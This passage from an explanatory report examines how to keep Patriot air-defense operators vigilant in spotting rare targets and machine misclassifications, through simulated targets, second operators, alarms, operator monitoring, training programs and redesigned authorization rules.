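Telling people whether they had caught each signal kept up detection on the Clock Test, but this feedback is possible only if somebody knows which events are signals. Airports solve this problem by creating their own signals. In threat image projection, a computer adds a prerecorded picture of a weapon or other threat to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, the computer reveals the added picture and records a hit or a miss.

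In the four-month airport study, about one image in 45 contained a fictional threat. Inserting them makes targets less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect, and gives the screener feedback within seconds. It also lets the airport calculate a hit rate, which it could not do from real threats because nobody knows how many go undetected.

The score is meaningful only if the fictional threats look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, and examines visual flaws and unlikely combinations of threat and baggage in the projected images. Screeners who learn to recognize such flaws could score well and still miss a real weapon. At Fort Bliss, Bergum and Lehr tried false signals that looked different from real ones, and these were not among the most effective remedies.

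An air force could insert simulated aircraft into a radar display in the same way. An operator who had gone months without a real target would then have something to find on every shift. For an operator whose only job is to find targets, this is probably the most promising remedy after relief.

Adding simulated targets to a live weapon's display could be deadly. If the system fired at a simulated missile, the interceptor might home in on a real aircraft, as Hawley believes happened to the F/A-18 in 2003. A crew might also reasonably assume that a real missile was another test if it learned how rare real ones were. A console staffed around the clock that showed one practice target per eight-hour shift and a real one every six months would show about 540 practice targets for every real one.

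At an airport, that assumption does little harm, because the screener reports the threat anyway and the computer immediately shows whether it was real. An air defense system would have to reveal the test after the operator responded but before any launcher could fire. It would also have to remove the practice target at once if a real attack began. A safer design would show simulated tracks on the operator's display without sending them to the computer that controls the launchers.

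Practice at stopping the machine's mistakes is harder to arrange, because the console would have to show a convincing simulated engagement. Moving operators to a simulator for part of each shift would be safer, and instructors could give them immediate feedback on missed errors and unnecessary stops. The unit would again need extra operators, this time to cover the empty seats.

### A second operator

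Two operators can detect more signals than one if they miss different signals. Suppose each detects 70% of signals and their misses are unrelated. Only 9% of signals will be missed by both, so the pair will detect 91%. If they always miss the same signals, the second operator adds nothing. If their misses are unrelated but each watches less carefully because the other is there, and detects only 50%, the pair will detect 75%, hardly more than the 70% that one careful operator would detect alone.

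At Fort Bliss, pairs who could discuss the signals and received a team score kept their detection rate high for 90 minutes. Pairs who could talk about anything except the signals and received separate scores did not do significantly better than people watching alone. The benefit therefore seems to have come from combining two people's detections, not simply from having company. Partners' individual scores were strongly correlated (0.71 with frequent signals and 0.77 with rare ones), which suggests that a careless partner may make the other careless too.

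Other experiments have had mixed results from adding a second watcher. *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists five in which teams did better than individuals, and at least one in which they did worse. In another, a partner's presence helped only if the partner could see how well the person was doing. This may explain why having an officer supervise the trainees worked. A supervisor who sat through every watch would take as much staff time as another operator, but one who visited at unpredictable times might provide some of the benefit.

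A Patriot cabin already has two people at displays, but this did not prevent the 2003 shootdowns. A second operator can compensate for the first one's lapse, but if both see the same false missile track, they may well make the same mistake. The second operator would be more useful with a different source of information.

The effect of a second operator also depends on the rule for combining the two decisions. Suppose that each operator approves 95% of shots at real missiles and 10% of shots at friendly aircraft, and that their errors are unrelated. If both must approve, the crew will fire at 1% of the friendly aircraft and about 90% of the missiles. In automatic mode, where either operator might be able to stop a shot, a second person would catch more of the machine's mistakes but also stop more correct engagements.

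### Alarms and monitoring the operator

With an alarm, an operator does not need to watch continuously for whatever triggers it. Sound is particularly useful because it reaches someone who is looking away, and people generally do better when they can both see and hear a signal than when they can do only one. A reliable alarm could remove most of the problem for an operator who has to find targets.

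Few alarms are that reliable when targets are very rare. If an alarm goes off falsely twice per eight-hour shift and a real target appears every six months, crews will hear about 1,080 false alarms for each real one. Operators may start to ignore the alarm or switch it off. Patriot soldiers interviewed by Drzymala and colleagues described turning off or ignoring alerts as a sign that an operator did not understand which mode the system was in.

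An ordinary alarm also cannot warn the crew that the machine has mistaken an aircraft for a missile, because the alarm depends on the same classification. A more useful alarm would check the classification against other evidence. It might sound when a supposed missile had flown along an airliner's route for ten minutes, or when its symbol changed just as an expected aircraft began to descend. This would give the operator a specific reason to doubt the classification, but the alarm would have to sound while there was still time to hold fire.

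Another approach is to monitor the operator, using a camera that can detect closed eyes or sensors that can record brain or heart activity. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* describes tests of such methods with professional air traffic controllers. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* links performance on a vigilance task to changes in cardiac vagal tone, a measure of how the nervous system regulates the heart. It also stresses that people's responses differ greatly. Hemmerich and colleagues note that a decline may be clear in a group's average but hard to see in an individual. A monitor would therefore probably need adjusting to each operator.

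False alarms are a problem here too. Suppose that an operator is inattentive for 5% of an eight-hour shift, or 24 minutes, and that a monitor checks once a minute. If the monitor detects 80% of the inattentive minutes but also flags 10% of the attentive ones, it will give about 19 correct warnings and 46 false ones. This might be acceptable if a warning is only a gentle prompt to look at the screen again, but the monitor would not be accurate enough to take someone off duty automatically. It also would not help an operator who is watching closely but has become too reluctant to report anything.

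### Training Patriot crews

Training can change what operators expect and how well they recognize a target, and its effects depend partly on how often signals appear in practice. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first practise with frequent signals tend to detect more signals later. Gawron, however, reports a smaller decrement when signals were rare in training. Trainers might therefore begin with frequent targets, so that operators learn to recognize them, and then make targets rarer. None of the experiments described here tested this sequence over months of duty.

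It is hard to give Patriot crews realistic practice at keeping watch, because they seldom monitor the system for long periods until they deploy. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators about eight problems in supervising the system. The soldiers considered an incomplete understanding of how it works the most harmful. Uncritical acceptance of its recommendations ranked near the bottom, in many cases because the soldiers thought the Army's training had already dealt with it. More experienced soldiers were more aware that people may rely more on automation as their vigilance declines over a long duty period.

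The researchers proposed seven changes to training.

| Proposed change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Develop standard measures of supervisory skills | Evaluations often score only the outcome, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile |
| Teach why the system behaves as it does | Training concentrates on procedures |
| Teach early how the crew fits into the wider command network | Operators may not know who has the information they need |
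| Practise predicting the later consequences of actions, in team exercises away from the console | Operators may consider only the immediate effects |
| Teach crews how to divide work and communicate | Many crews work this out by trial and error |
| Teach which data and messages crews need to understand the situation | Soldiers and evaluators may understand "situational awareness" differently |
| Train operators in one another's roles before deployment | Operators often have to do two jobs at once |

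These proposals come from interviews and earlier research, and Drzymala and colleagues did not test whether they improve performance. None directly prevents a decline in vigilance over a watch. The second might help an alert operator recognize a machine's mistake, and the last would make it easier to rotate three people through two seats.

The Army has tested one training program of this general kind. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a desktop program that shows users a series of air battles and asks them to make decisions and identify the information they relied on. It then compares their answers with those of experienced Patriot operators. The program does not imitate the real controls, so soldiers can use it outside a classified facility.

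Twenty soldiers took about two and a quarter hours to complete it. They averaged 76% on the introductory battles, 64% on the intermediate ones and between 42% and 53% on the three advanced ones. The battles got harder and the program gave less help, so the falling scores do not show that the soldiers failed to learn. Afterwards, they rated their skills as significantly better in six of 11 areas, including setting priorities and anticipating the intent of hostile aircraft.

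Recognizing and countering wrongly classified tracks, the skill most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, was not among the six. The average rating did rise, from 3.7 to 4.3 on a 0-to-7 scale, but the change was of borderline statistical significance. The soldiers gave both their "before" and "after" ratings once they had finished, and people who have just spent two hours on training may expect to have improved. Graves and colleagues did not test later performance or include a comparison group. The program also scored agreement with experts, although some problems had no single correct answer.

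After 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended training with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares warned that rehearsing the errors of 2003 would not be enough, because the next ones would be different. Operators need to learn that the system is usually right but can be wrong in unfamiliar ways. Too much practice with errors could make operators distrust the system when real missiles arrive, so exercises should also include correct engagements and give crews credit for letting those proceed.

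### Changing the job

If people cannot reliably watch for a machine's rare mistakes, designers can change the operator's task. The most direct change is to require the operator to authorize each shot, instead of only allowing a veto, so that the weapon holds its fire when the operator's attention lapses. The Defense Science Board moved in this direction when it advised the Army to give Patriot operators more control over engagements.

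Authorization has two main disadvantages. After hundreds of correct recommendations, an operator may approve the next one out of habit, so the console should require a specific check, such as looking up the track's speed, before it accepts an approval. Authorization also causes delay. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and each approval takes five seconds, one operator can approve only 12 shots in that time, so eight missiles will get through even if the operator makes no mistakes and every interceptor hits.

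Hawley accepts that a mass attack of this kind requires extensive automation, and warns that operators who distrust the system and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed. A low cut-off for firing makes sense in such an attack, as it did for Safeguard, because nearly every target is real and few friendly aircraft may be nearby. An operator who examined every track could do more harm than one who let the system fire automatically.

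Another redesign gives the operator active work between alerts, such as identifying aircraft by hand or checking them against flight plans. This could keep the operator familiar with the traffic, so that a sudden missile symbol on a known aircraft would look suspicious. It may also make the change from a quiet night to a battle less abrupt. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people who switched from a slow rate of events to a fast one detected considerably fewer signals than people who worked at the fast rate throughout.

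The extra work could also distract the operator at a critical moment, as other tasks did in Parasuraman's experiments. It should therefore involve the aircraft the operator has to protect, and the operator should be able to drop it immediately. Routine reports or equipment checks might keep the operator awake without helping them understand what is on the screen.

The third option is to limit automatic mode to declared threats. Commanders might allow automatic fire only at ballistic missiles from a specified area during a specified period, and require authorization for everything else. This would preserve the system's speed against a mass attack and reduce the danger to aircraft elsewhere. It would also give operators more of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", which are scarce in Patriot's nearly all-or-nothing automatic mode.

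The limit works only if the machine classifies the target correctly. A rule allowing automatic fire only at ballistic missiles would not have saved the F/A-18's pilot in 2003 if, as Hawley believes, the system was firing at a false ballistic missile track. The system would also have needed confirmation from a different kind of sensor, or a block on firing into airspace where friendly aircraft were flying. Either safeguard could delay or prevent a shot at a real missile.

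Someone also has to declare the threat in time. Before an expected attack, a rested senior officer can consult several sources and decide when to turn automatic mode on and off. In a surprise attack, the first missiles will arrive while the weapon still needs authorization, and the operator who must respond may be hours into a quiet watch.
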